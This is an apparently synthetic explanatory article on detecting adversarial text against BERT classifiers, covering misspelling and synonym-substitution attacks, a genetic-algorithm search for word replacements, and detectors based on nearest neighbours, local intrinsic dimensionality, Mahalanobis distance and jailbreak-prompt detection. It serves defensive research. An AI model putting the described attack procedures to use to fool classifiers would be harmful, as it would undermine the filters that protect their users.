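# Detecting adversarial text with nearest-neighbour, influence-function and Mahalanobis-distance methods from image classification

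## Adversarial text and the idea of an adversarial subspace

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, keeping its meaning, so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Researchers first studied such inputs in image recognition, from 2013 onward. Adding noise too faint for a person to notice can change an image classifier's answer. Text classifiers have the same weakness, and people exploited a crude form of it earlier. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton note in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) that spammers misspell words to get past filters while keeping the message readable.

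A detector is a second program that checks each input for tampering. Image researchers built detectors from the numbers a network computes internally, because adversarial images tend to occupy unusual positions among them. *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples* (Tonni and Dras, 2023) adapts two of these detectors to text and compares them with several existing text detectors. In its tests, the attacker does not know a detector is in use.

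### From a sentence to a label

Tonni and Dras attacked a classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. BERT first splits a text into word pieces, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. Each piece becomes a vector, or list of numbers. BERT-base, the smaller of the original versions, passes these vectors through twelve layers in turn, and every layer recomputes each piece's vector from those of all the other pieces. BERT also places a marker before the first word of every input. Classifiers typically use the marker's vector from the last layer to represent the whole text, as Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022) explain in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*. Further layers, trained for the task, turn that vector into a score z_c for each class c. The softmax function converts the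 scores into probabilities, p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the most probable class becomes the label.

Each layer computes a vector for an input, called the input's learned representation at that layer. Training adjusts the network until a flat boundary in the last layer separates most positive reviews from most negative ones. Changing a word changes the word pieces, which changes the representations in successive layers. The attack succeeds if the final representation lands on the wrong side of the boundary. The classifier under attack is called the target model.

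Tonni and Dras give the example of a short review that praises a film about extraterrestrials. Their BERT classifier labels the original review correctly but mislabels two altered versions of it.

| Version | Wording at the points of change | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "alien visits … appropriate depth and loving warmth" | Positive |
| Character-level attack | "alien visits … appr0priate depth and loving warDmth" | Negative |
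| Word-level attack | "alien trips … adequate depth and loving warmth" | Negative |

The misspellings affect the first step, where BERT can no longer find the familiar words in its vocabulary and has to build them from fragments. Pruthi and colleagues found that misspellings are more effective against models that work with word pieces or single characters than against models that look up whole words. A whole-word model treats nearly every misspelling as the same unknown word, whereas a word-piece model receives a different input for each one, which gives the attacker many more variants to try. The word-level version contains no spelling errors, but "adequate" is fainter praise than "appropriate", so a little of the shift towards the negative may reflect a real change in tone.

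### Pixels and words

Someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel slightly. Attacks usually limit the largest change to any pixel, ‖x − x′‖∞ < ε, where x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and ε is a threshold below what the eye can detect. The attacker can stay within this limit while following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to all the pixels raises the network's error fastest.

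Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, point out that a sentence consists of discrete tokens. Nothing lies halfway between "visits" and "trips", so there is no gradient with respect to the words themselves, and an attacker cannot change them in small steps along one. An attacker could work on the word vectors, which are continuous, and replace every word with one that has a nearby vector, but a reader would notice the result at once. Attackers therefore search for replacements by trying one, querying the model and keeping the changes that help the attack.

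Every change to a text is visible, so it is less clear than with images what should count as an adversarial example. The working criterion is that people would still assign the original label. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered film reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. The volunteers also rated how far each altered review differed from its source, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which the researchers call a small difference, although it is close to the middle of the scale. Some successful attacks do not meet the criterion. In one of Tonni and Dras's examples, the word-level attack changes "figure of speech" to "digit of speech", which makes the sentence meaningless because "digit" can replace "figure" only when it means a number.

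### Training a robust model or detecting the attack

The standard way to make the target model itself robust is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. It worked poorly on text in early studies. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 altered reviews to their training set; the retrained model classified those reviews almost perfectly but resisted new attacks no better than before. Pruthi and colleagues cut a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 64.1% by swapping two letters in one word of each sentence, and adversarial training raised it only to 69.2%. They did better with a separate word-recognition model that corrected misspellings before classification, which restored accuracy to 88.3% against swaps and to 78.0% against added letters. This defence doesn't help against attacks that replace words with other correctly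 spelled words.

The other approach is to leave the target model unchanged and screen its inputs. Up to 2022, most detectors of adversarial text were search-based, meaning that they replaced or repaired suspicious words and measured how the model's output changed. A representation-space detector instead uses the position of the input's learned representation, and can in principle detect both misspellings and synonym substitutions. It works only if the representations of normal and adversarial inputs differ in position in some regular way.

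### Adversarial subspaces

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, describe that difference for images. They propose that each adversarial example is surrounded by a connected region, called an adversarial subspace, in which every point misleads the classifier in a similar way. Unlike a subspace in linear algebra, this region need not be flat. Such regions can exist among the raw inputs and among the representations at each layer of the network.

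The idea depends on a picture of normal data known as the manifold model. A representation may contain 768 numbers, yet the representations of real film reviews do not fill all 768 dimensions. On this model they gather on thin curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions, called data submanifolds, much as the print on a crumpled page occupies a two-dimensional surface inside a three-dimensional room. Ma and colleagues collected four properties of adversarial subspaces from earlier work:

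1. They have low probability, so naturally occurring inputs seldom fall in them.
2. They are contiguous and multidimensional. From an adversarial point one can move some way in several independent directions and still mislead the classifier.
3. They lie close to a data submanifold but off it, like a speck of dust hovering just above the page.
4. Their class distribution differs from that of the nearest submanifold. An altered review may sit beside the surface of positive reviews, in a region that the classifier labels negative.

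The earlier studies disagreed on some of these properties. According to Ma and colleagues, Christian Szegedy and co-workers (2013) described adversarial inputs as low-probability pockets scattered densely through the space, whereas Ian Goodfellow and co-workers (2014) argued for one continuous region with many dimensions. The list's low probability comes from Szegedy's description and its shape from Goodfellow's. The third property comes from Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin (2016). Florian Tramèr and co-workers (2017) added that adversarial examples transfer more readily when their subspace has more independent directions. An example transfers if it was made to mislead one model and also misleads another. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no definitive method could yet reliably tell adversarial regions from normal ones.

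All of this evidence concerns images, and it may not hold for text. Raw sentences do not form a continuous space that could contain a connected adversarial region, so the hypothesis makes sense only for learned representations. Ma and colleagues also reason that an attack on an image can leave the data submanifold in almost any direction because it can adjust every coordinate of the input. Swapping a synonym also changes many coordinates of a text's representation, but the attacker cannot control them individually. Liu and colleagues add that distances between text representations do not perfectly match differences in meaning as people judge them, and that attacks on text change the wording without aiming for a particular position in representation space. An adversarial text might therefore not occupy an unusual position, though experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

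### The character attack and the word attack

Tonni and Dras used one attack that changes spelling and one that changes word choice. They used Liu and colleagues' implementations of both, which differ from the original designs.

The character attack comes from Pruthi and colleagues, who allow four edits: swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, adding a letter, and replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The attack changes only letters inside a word and skips stopwords (very common words such as "the") and words of fewer than four letters, because people easily read scrambled words when the first and last letters are in place. For a one-character attack, the program tries every permitted edit until one flips the label. For a two-character attack, it keeps the edit that left the model least confident, then tries every edit on the remaining words. A sentence counts as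 robust only if no edit it tries changes the label. By this strict measure, two edits per sentence were enough to reduce classifiers' accuracy to the level of guessing.

The later implementation edits randomly selected words until the label flips or the number of edits reaches a cap. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "This" becomes "TZyTis" and "together" becomes "tpgthr", so a single word can be edited several times, and stopwords no longer appear to be protected. Texts altered this heavily are probably easier to detect than texts with the one-letter changes that Pruthi and colleagues searched for.

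The word attack of Alzantot and colleagues needs no access to the inside of the target model, only its predictions and confidence scores. It is a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds better candidates from a population of existing ones. Its basic step has four parts:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms and skipping articles and prepositions.
2. Find up to eight nearest neighbours of the word in a set of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted so that neighbours are synonyms.
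3. Keep the four that fit the surrounding words best according to a language model.
4. Insert the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label the attacker wants.

Sixty such variants of the text form the first generation. If none flips the label, the algorithm picks pairs of parents, favouring variants that came closer to the wrong label. It builds a child from each pair by taking each word at random from one parent or the other. It then applies the basic step to the child and repeats the cycle for at most 20 generations. The attack succeeded on 97% of film reviews against the researchers' own models, which were smaller than BERT, and changed 14.7% of the words on average.

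They also tried the attack on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or is neutral to a hypothesis. It succeeded 70% of the time, with 23% of the words changed. Hypotheses averaged only nine words, which gave the attack few words to change, but changing one can be enough. Replacing "runner" with "racer" in a sentence about a finish line changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction.

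Alzantot and colleagues allowed the attack to change at most 20% of the words in a review and 25% in an inference example, where it could change only the hypothesis. The version in *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework for attacks on language models, also has a 20% limit and leaves the premise unchanged. Liu and colleagues used a faster language model and chose only synonyms of the original words, so that repeated replacements cannot drift away from them. They also set much looser limits on the number of changes, and in the "digit of speech" example the attack altered both premise and hypothesis.

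### The 2023 test bed

Tonni and Dras built their target model by adding three layers to the case-sensitive version of BERT-base: a fully connected layer of 768 units, a dropout layer that randomly switches off half the units during training, and a second fully connected layer of 768 units. They trained one copy to classify sentiment on IMDB film reviews and another to perform inference on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many genres. In both cases they trained the whole network for three epochs (passes over the training data). The MultiNLI test pairs are "mismatched", meaning they come from different kinds of sources than the training pairs, which makes the task harder.

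| | IMDB | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sentiment analysis | Natural language inference |
| Classes | 2 | 3 |
| Average length in words | 262 | 34 |
| Maximum input length in tokens | 512 | 256 |
| Training / validation / test examples | 20,000 / 5,000 / 25,000 | 314,162 / 78,540 / 9,832 |
| Accuracy on unaltered test examples | 92.90% | 82.01% |
| Correctly classified test examples | 23,226 | 8,062 |
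| Most character edits per text | 256 | 128 |
| Most word changes per text | 102 | 51 |
| Adversarial examples, character attack | 12,299 | 7,028 |
| Adversarial examples, word attack | 9,627 | 3,240 |
| Accuracy under character attack | 36.56% | 48.48% |
| Accuracy under word attack | 69.99% | 68.64% |

The number of changes is capped at half the maximum input length for the character attack and one fifth for the word attack. (Tonni and Dras's appendix calls the word cap a minimum, evidently a slip, since Liu and colleagues give the same numbers as a maximum.) For film reviews the word cap is 102, about 39% of the words in an average review. For inference pairs it is 51, which is more than the number of words in an average pair, so there it has no effect. The word attack still produced few adversarial examples on MultiNLI. If it was run on every correctly classified pair, it succeeded on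 about 40% of them, compared with 87% for the character attack.

The percentages in the last two rows of the table come from a second BERT, trained on the same data as the target model but with a different random seed, according to Liu and colleagues, who report the same four figures. The target model's own accuracy would be zero, because the collection includes only adversarial examples that it gets wrong. The figures therefore measure how often examples made to fool one model also fool another. The second BERT misclassified about 63% of the misspelt film reviews and about 30% of those with replaced words. Other language models were more resistant. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with a different training recipe, still classified 86.13% of the misspelt reviews correctly. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) also reports that adversarial texts transfer between models. On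 Tramèr's account of images, transfer is expected if the adversarial subspaces of different models overlap. The text figures are consistent with a partial overlap, which is larger for misspellings than for synonyms when the second model is another BERT.

Tonni and Dras paired each adversarial text with its original. They used at most 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 texts, for each combination of task and attack, because one of their detectors requires a lot of computation. They trained each detector on four fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest. The word attack on MultiNLI yielded only 3,240 pairs, so its test set has about 1,300 texts instead of 2,000. Chance alone can move a measured accuracy of 90% on 2,000 texts by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction, and an accuracy of 70% on 1,300 texts by about 2.5 points, so smaller gaps between two detectors mean little.

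### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is the share of texts that a detector correctly classifies as normal or adversarial. The two groups are equally large in this test bed, so random guessing would score 50%. Real traffic is rarely so balanced. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are adversarial and a detector classifies 90% of each group correctly, it catches 9 of the 10 attacks but also raises 99 false alarms.

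The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random normal one. Unlike accuracy, it does not depend on the threshold at which a suspicion score raises an alarm. If two adversarial texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two normal texts score 0.7 and 0.2, the adversarial text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1.0 to perfect separation. Ma and colleagues report their image results as AUCs.

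The true negative rate at 95% true positive rate is the share of the negative group that a detector identifies correctly when its threshold is set to recognise 95% of the positive group. Its meaning depends on which group is called "positive". Ma and colleagues use the term for adversarial inputs, while Tonni and Dras use it for normal ones. If normal inputs are positive, a rate of 80% means that the detector stops 80% of attacks and lets 95% of ordinary texts through. If adversarial inputs are positive, the same rate means that it catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 20% of ordinary texts.

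## Nearest-neighbour measures: density, local dimensionality and label agreement

The simplest way to judge where a learned representation lies is to look at the training examples around it. A detector can measure how close they are, how their distances from it are distributed, or which labels they have. Researchers tested all three measures on images in 2017 and 2018, and had applied the distance-based ones to text by 2022.

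### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial images lie off the data submanifolds, so that few training images should lie near them. They measured the crowding in the network's last hidden layer, where they expected the submanifolds to have a simpler shape than among raw pixels. For an input x that the network assigns to class t, the density is

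K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²),

where φ(x) is the learned representation of x and the sum runs over the training examples x_i of class t. A training example adds nearly 1 if it is close to x and nearly 0 if it is far away. The bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. If it is too small, the gaps between training examples look empty; if it is too large, the estimate smooths over real gaps. Only the predicted class counts, so if the network reads an altered 4 as a 9, the detector compares it with 9s.

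Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits through an attack that alters the image in many small steps. The density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the step where the label changed. Some adversarial points may end up so close to the wrong class's submanifold that their density looks normal. To catch those, Feinman and colleagues also measured how much the network's output varied when random units were switched off. A classifier combining both measures reached an AUC of 0.926 on handwritten digits, 0.902 on house numbers and 0.855 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

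Ma and colleagues constructed a case in which density cannot distinguish an adversarial point from a normal one. Both points have 50 neighbours, a mean distance to them of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92. They differ in how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this growth, and its estimate is about 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

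### Deriving LID

Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In m dimensions the volume V grows in proportion to r^m, so two measurements are enough to recover the dimension:

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

For the circle this gives ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. A data set has no volume, but one can ask how many examples lie within a given distance. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn example lies within distance r of x. Putting F in place of V, and comparing r with a slightly larger radius, gives

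LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r),

where F′ is the rate at which F increases. The LID at x is the limit of this expression as r shrinks to zero. If the data fill an m-dimensional surface evenly, then F(r) = c·r^m for some constant c, and the formula gives exactly m. Real data are less regular, so the result is rarely a whole number.

A program does not know F. It has only the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_k from x to its k nearest neighbours. Suppose that F grows as r^m out to the distance r_k. The probability density of a single neighbour distance r is then m·r^(m−1) / r_k^m, and the log-likelihood of all k distances is

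k ln m + (m − 1) Σ ln r_i − k m ln r_k.

Setting its derivative with respect to m to zero gives k/m + Σ ln(r_i/r_k) = 0. Solving for m yields the estimator that Ma and colleagues took from Laurent Amsaleg and co-workers (2015):

estimated LID = −[ (1/k) Σ ln(r_i/r_k) ]⁻¹.

In words, it is minus the inverse of the mean log ratio. Two invented points with four neighbours each show how it behaves.

| Distances to neighbours | ln(r_i/r_k) | Mean | Estimated LID |
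|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.693, −0.357, −0.105, 0 | −0.289 | 3.5 |
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 1.0 | −0.105, −0.051, −0.020, 0 | −0.044 | 22.6 |

The first point's neighbours lie at gradually increasing distances. The second point has none closer than 0.90, then four at nearly the same distance, as happens in a space of many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The LID depends only on the ratios between the distances, so halving every distance in a row would raise the density but leave the LID unchanged.

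### Why a point off the surface scores high

A point above a surface has no neighbour on that surface closer than its own height, but it has many only slightly further away. If the point in the first row of the table and its neighbours lie on a flat surface, lifting the point straight up by 1.0 changes each distance r to √(r² + 1). The four distances become 1.12, 1.22, 1.35 and 1.41, and the estimated LID rises from 3.5 to 9.3. Lifting the point by only 0.1 leaves the estimate at 3.5. LID can therefore reveal only displacements that are reasonably large compared with the distances to the neighbours.

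Ma and colleagues expect the LID of a normal example to be close to the dimension of its submanifold. An attack can move an image off that submanifold in almost any direction, so the adversarial example should have a much higher LID. Its neighbours are also likely to come from more than one submanifold, and together they span more dimensions than any one of those submanifolds.

They estimated LID at every layer, counting steps such as pooling and dropout, so each CIFAR-10 image received 26 scores. To save computation, they looked for neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images instead of the whole training set, with k set to 20 or 30. A logistic regression then turned the scores into a probability:

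P(adversarial) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁·LID₁ + … + w_L·LID_L))).

Training sets the constant b and the weights w from labelled examples. A layer whose score is uninformative gets a weight near zero, and a layer in which adversarial inputs have a lower LID can get a negative weight. The training data contained normal images, adversarial images, and images with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. The noisy images were labelled non-adversarial so that the detector would not learn to flag every altered image.

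On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images became distinguishable only in the last, fully connected layers, and the gap was widest at the softmax output. The table gives the AUC for this data set.

| Attack | Kernel density | Density and output variation | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the gradient | 0.649 | 0.704 | 0.824 |
| Small steps until the label changes | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0.825 |
| A fixed, larger number of small steps | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
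| Changing the most effective pixels, two at a time | 0.858 | 0.889 | 0.959 |
| Numerical optimisation of the whole image | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.989 |

LID did best against every attack. Against two of them its AUC was still only about 0.82.

### Label agreement: deep k-nearest neighbours

LID takes no account of the neighbours' labels. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, built a method on them. When a network misclassifies an altered image, the early layers may still place it among images of its true class, and only later layers move it to the wrong one. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) looks for that inconsistency:

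1. Run the input through the target model and record its representation at every layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training examples whose representations point in the most similar direction, and note their labels.
3. For each possible label j, count the neighbours across all layers whose label is not j. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j).
4. Compare the count with a calibration set of labelled examples held out from training. The score p_j(x) is the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity, computed with their true labels, is at least α(x, j).

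DkNN outputs the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility. A low credibility means that few correctly labelled examples have as little support from their neighbours as the input does.

Take an invented positive review that an attack has turned negative in the eyes of a three-layer model, with k = 5.

| Layer | Positive neighbours | Negative neighbours |
|---|---|---|
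| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |

The nonconformity is 10 for "negative" and 5 for "positive". If 2 of 100 calibration reviews have a count of 10 or more and 12 have a count of 5 or more, the scores are 0.02 and 0.12. DkNN then restores the label "positive", but its credibility of only 0.12 marks the review as suspicious.

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. On traffic signs altered by an optimisation-based attack, accuracy rose from 3.0% for the plain network to 74.5% for DkNN. Against an attack that takes many small gradient steps, accuracy rose only from 6.5% to 13.6%, perhaps because those images had acquired real features of the wrong class. Most adversarial images from this second attack still had a credibility below 0.5, whereas the plain network often gave its wrong answers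 a probability above 0.9. Credibility also falls for ordinary inputs that are hard to classify, so a detector based on it will raise some false alarms.

### LID on BERT, and the MDRE detector

Liu and colleagues applied LID to text with few changes. They took the vector of the marker at the start of the input from each of BERT's twelve layers, estimated LID at each layer, and gave the twelve scores to a logistic regression. They tried neighbourhoods of 10 to 40, 100 and 1,000 texts. A tight cluster and a loose one with the same proportions have the same LID, so Liu and colleagues are not quite right to describe a low LID as a sign of compact neighbours.

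They also proposed a detector of their own, the MultiDistance Representation Ensemble Method (MDRE). It assumes that texts with the same predicted label lie on one submanifold. An attack moves a text from its own submanifold towards another without quite reaching it, so the text should lie unusually far from the training examples that share its new label. MDRE measures this gap in four language models: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART. For each model j it computes

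d_j(x) = min ‖H_j(x) − H_j(x_i)‖,

where H_j(x) is the model's representation of the text and the minimum runs over all training examples x_i to which the target model gives the same label as x. A logistic regression combines the four distances. The researchers used several models because they doubted that distances in any single one would match differences in meaning well enough.

Besides the character and word attacks, they tested a phrase attack that translates a text into other languages and back, and keeps the result if it scores as equivalent in meaning but changes the label. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row shows the better of two search-based detectors. They did not apply either one to the phrase attack.

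| Detector | IMDB, character | IMDB, word | IMDB, phrase | MultiNLI, character | MultiNLI, word | MultiNLI, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 91.42 | 84.06 | 90.93 | 73.28 | 58.49 | 61.46 |
| MDRE | 91.93 | 75.62 | 95.05 | 70.16 | 63.19 | 68.09 |
| MDRE with BERT alone | 89.41 | 75.41 | 91.29 | 61.02 | 59.03 | 63.82 |
| Search-based | 89.36 | 79.58 | – | 74.96 | 61.37 | – |

LID and MDRE both average about 77% over the six columns, while LID usually scores near or above 90% on images. Both methods work much better on film reviews than on inference pairs. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower MultiNLI scores to its mismatched test set, where normal pairs from unfamiliar sources also lie far from the training data. The three extra models in MDRE add nine points on misspelt inference pairs but almost nothing on reviews with replaced words.

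MDRE's distances seem to depend more on how unusual the whole text has become than on whether the models disagree about its label. If MDRE worked because other models still placed the text with its true class, far from the class that the target model predicted, a version using only RoBERTa's distances should do better on reviews that RoBERTa classifies correctly more often. But that version reached just 66% accuracy on word-altered reviews, 87% of which RoBERTa classified correctly, and 93% on back-translated reviews, where RoBERTa was correct only 32% of the time.

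If so, harmless oddities could set off the detector too. Ma and colleagues guarded against this with noisy images, but the text experiments had no equivalent group, such as reviews with typing errors that leave the prediction unchanged. The accuracies therefore show that the detectors can tell attacked texts from clean ones, but not that they can tell attacks from careless writing. Liu and colleagues warn that noisy normal texts would affect the results.

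### A contrary report and a simpler distance

In the same year Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, reported that LID "does not work well" against attacks on text. The remark is a single sentence in an appendix, without figures. They used a simpler baseline of their own instead, called DIST. It takes the K nearest training examples from each class and averages their distances from the input, giving one average d_c for each class c. If the target model predicts class i, the score is

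d_i − min d_c, with the minimum taken over all classes c other than i.

An adversarial text is made from a text of another class, and it may still be closer to that original class than to the predicted one. Suppose the model labels an altered review negative, and its average distance is 4.3 to negative reviews and 4.0 to positive ones. Its score is 4.3 − 4.0 = +0.3, while an ordinary negative review with distances of 2.5 and 6.0 scores −3.5. DIST uses 600 neighbours per class, so a single odd training example has little influence on the score. Such an example can matter more in MDRE, which uses only one neighbour in each model.

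Yin and colleagues tested DIST on four data sets: SST-2 (short film-review sentences), AG News (news topics), Yelp (customer reviews) and SNLI (inference pairs). The first figure in each table cell is the AUC of DIST, and the second is the AUC of a detector that flags inputs whose highest softmax probability is low.

| Attack on BERT | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (words) | 0.879 / 0.880 | 0.959 / 0.975 | 0.906 / 0.906 | 0.745 / 0.836 |
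| BAE (words) | 0.789 / 0.790 | 0.962 / 0.960 | 0.894 / 0.895 | 0.679 / 0.714 |
| Pruthi (characters) | 0.829 / 0.826 | 0.921 / 0.915 | 0.882 / 0.887 | 0.651 / 0.692 |
| TextBugger (characters) | 0.906 / 0.905 | 0.962 / 0.973 | 0.902 / 0.898 | 0.826 / 0.890 |

The two detectors are within two points of each other on the first three data sets, but DIST is clearly worse on inference pairs. As Yin and colleagues suggest, comparing distances to different classes may give little information beyond the target model's own confidence. Most text attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the altered text is near the decision boundary, where the model's confidence is low and the distances to two classes are similar. Good results for DIST on such texts are therefore weak evidence that adversarial texts occupy a separate region.

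### Why the two groups may disagree about LID

The results of Liu and colleagues may conflict only partly with the later remark that LID does not work well. In their experiments, LID reached 58% on inference pairs with replaced words, which fits the remark. Their results on film reviews, between 84% and 91%, are harder to reconcile with it.

Supervision is the most likely explanation. Liu and colleagues trained their logistic regression on labelled adversarial texts from the same attack they tested on. For misspelt reviews, the training set was four fifths of the data, or nearly 20,000 texts, half of them adversarial. Yin and colleagues worked in a setting that bars detectors from training on adversarial examples, although they used about 100 attacked texts to choose DIST's settings. If they applied LID under the same restriction, they had to rely on a fixed rule, such as treating a high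 LID as suspicious. A trained classifier can learn that LID rises in some layers and falls in others.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a detector cannot safely assume adversarial text has a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than normal text, particularly when the attack uses misspellings. Chan, Liu and colleagues altered Wikipedia passages in six ways and fed them to GPT-2, an older language model that generates text. At each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the representations from the distances to each point's two nearest neighbours. Altering many characters, by random substitution or simulated typing errors, lowered the dimension in the early layers. Replacing tokens at random raised it more than any other change did. The experiment did not test LID as a detector, and its results may not carry over to BERT, which differs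 from GPT-2, or to attacks that change less text, since the heaviest alterations affected 30% or 50% of the characters or tokens.

The amount of editing probably also matters. When Yin and colleagues ran the character attack of Pruthi and colleagues on Yelp reviews, it changed the label of only 11.5%. The much looser version used by Liu and colleagues produced adversarial examples from at least 53% of the correctly classified IMDB reviews. Lighter editing should move a representation less, and LID barely changes when the movement is small relative to the distances to the neighbours. This can be only part of the explanation, because TextBugger, the other character attack that Yin and colleagues used, succeeded far more often.

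Liu and colleagues used the originals of successful attacks as their normal texts, whereas Yin and colleagues drew theirs at random. The originals were probably already near the decision boundary, which should have made detection harder for Liu and colleagues, yet they were the group that reported success. Comparing LID with and without labelled attacks on the same texts would show how much supervision contributes, but neither paper reports this. Without that comparison, the results on reviews support LID as a set of features for a trained classifier but are little evidence of its value as a score on its own.

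### Local dimension in newer language models

Work on LID since 2025 has mostly moved from altered inputs to harmful prompts. In *CurvaLID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to detect jailbreaks, prompts written to make a chatbot produce content it would normally refuse. They found that estimating LID token by token did not work because a token's nearest neighbours are often stopwords, which carry little meaning. So they represent each prompt by a single vector, as Liu and colleagues did with BERT's marker.

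The vector comes from a small separate network that they trained to recognise which of several collections of harmless prompts a text belongs to. Apart from a constant factor, their estimator equals μ/(w − μ), where μ is the mean distance to the k neighbours and w is the distance to the furthest of them. This gives 3.4 and 22.5 for the two invented points above, almost the same as the logarithmic formula. They combine LID with a measure of how sharply the direction changes from one word vector to the next, and report detecting about 99% of adversarial prompts. The result is only weak evidence about adversarial subspaces in the attacked model, because the detector never uses that model's representations. Jailbreaks may also be easier to recognise because they need not be slightly altered versions of harmless prompts and can differ from ordinary prompts in topic and style.

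Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, do use the model's own layers. They treat a prompt's token vectors as a cloud of points and estimate the cloud's dimension at each layer. The dimension peaks in the early to middle layers and rises when they shuffle the tokens. A linear classifier given the values from all layers can separate malicious from benign prompts before the model answers. This resembles the design of Ma and colleagues, but the dimension describes how a prompt's tokens spread relative to one another, not where the prompt lies among training examples. It also correlates strongly with how unpredictable the text is to the model on average, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty at each layer performed comparably. Part of the signal may therefore be that malicious prompts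 are less predictable.

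## Mahalanobis distance: scoring an input against each class

Nearest-neighbour measures depend on the few training examples closest to an input. A detector can instead summarise each class once, by the mean and spread of its learned representations, then measure how far an input lies from each summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built such a detector for images, and Tonni and Dras adapted it to text.

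Lee and colleagues wanted a single score for detecting both adversarial images and out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data. An example of the second kind is a house number shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles. Their method uses an already trained classifier without changing it.

### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

The method assumes that the representations of each class follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Let f be the representation of an input in the last hidden layer and μ_c the mean of class c. The covariance matrix S records how much the representations vary in each direction around their class mean. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share S, so their clouds of points have the same shape and differ only in position. The density of class c at f is proportional to

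exp(−½ (f − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μ_c)).

Multiplying out the exponent gives

−½ fᵀS⁻¹f + μ_cᵀS⁻¹f − ½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c.

Bayes' rule turns these densities into the probability of each class. It multiplies the density of class c by β_c, the share of inputs that belong to the class, and divides by the sum of the same product over all classes. The term −½ fᵀS⁻¹f does not depend on c, so it cancels. What remains is

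P(c | f) = exp(w_c·f + b_c) / Σ_j exp(w_j·f + b_j),

with w_c = S⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c + ln β_c. This is exactly a softmax over linear scores, the same form as the last step of an ordinary classifier. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the first term would differ between classes and would not cancel, and the boundaries between classes would generally be curved.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the representations in a trained softmax classifier "might" also follow Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance. The derivation shows only the converse, that such Gaussians lead to a softmax. Many other distributions do too, because any factor common to all the classes cancels. In the published NIPS reviews of *A Simple Unified Framework* (2018), one reviewer complained that the paper gave no reason for the shared covariance and doubted that the Gaussian assumption was reasonable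 except very deep in the network.

To support the assumption, Lee and colleagues assigned each image to the class with the closest mean, measured with S, and matched the accuracy of the softmax on three data sets. This is good evidence for the linear part of the formula. It cannot confirm the term that cancelled, because that term has no effect on the label. A detector still needs the term to tell whether an input is unusual for every class.

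### The score and a worked example

Both quantities come from the training data. The mean μ_c is the average representation of the training examples with label c. To obtain S, the program subtracts from each representation the mean of its own class and pools the results:

S = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ,

where N is the number of training examples. For representations of 768 numbers, S is a table of 768 rows and columns, with the variances on its diagonal. The score of an input x is

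M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class. A score near zero is normal and a very negative one is suspicious. Apart from constants, it is the logarithm of the density of the closest class at that point.

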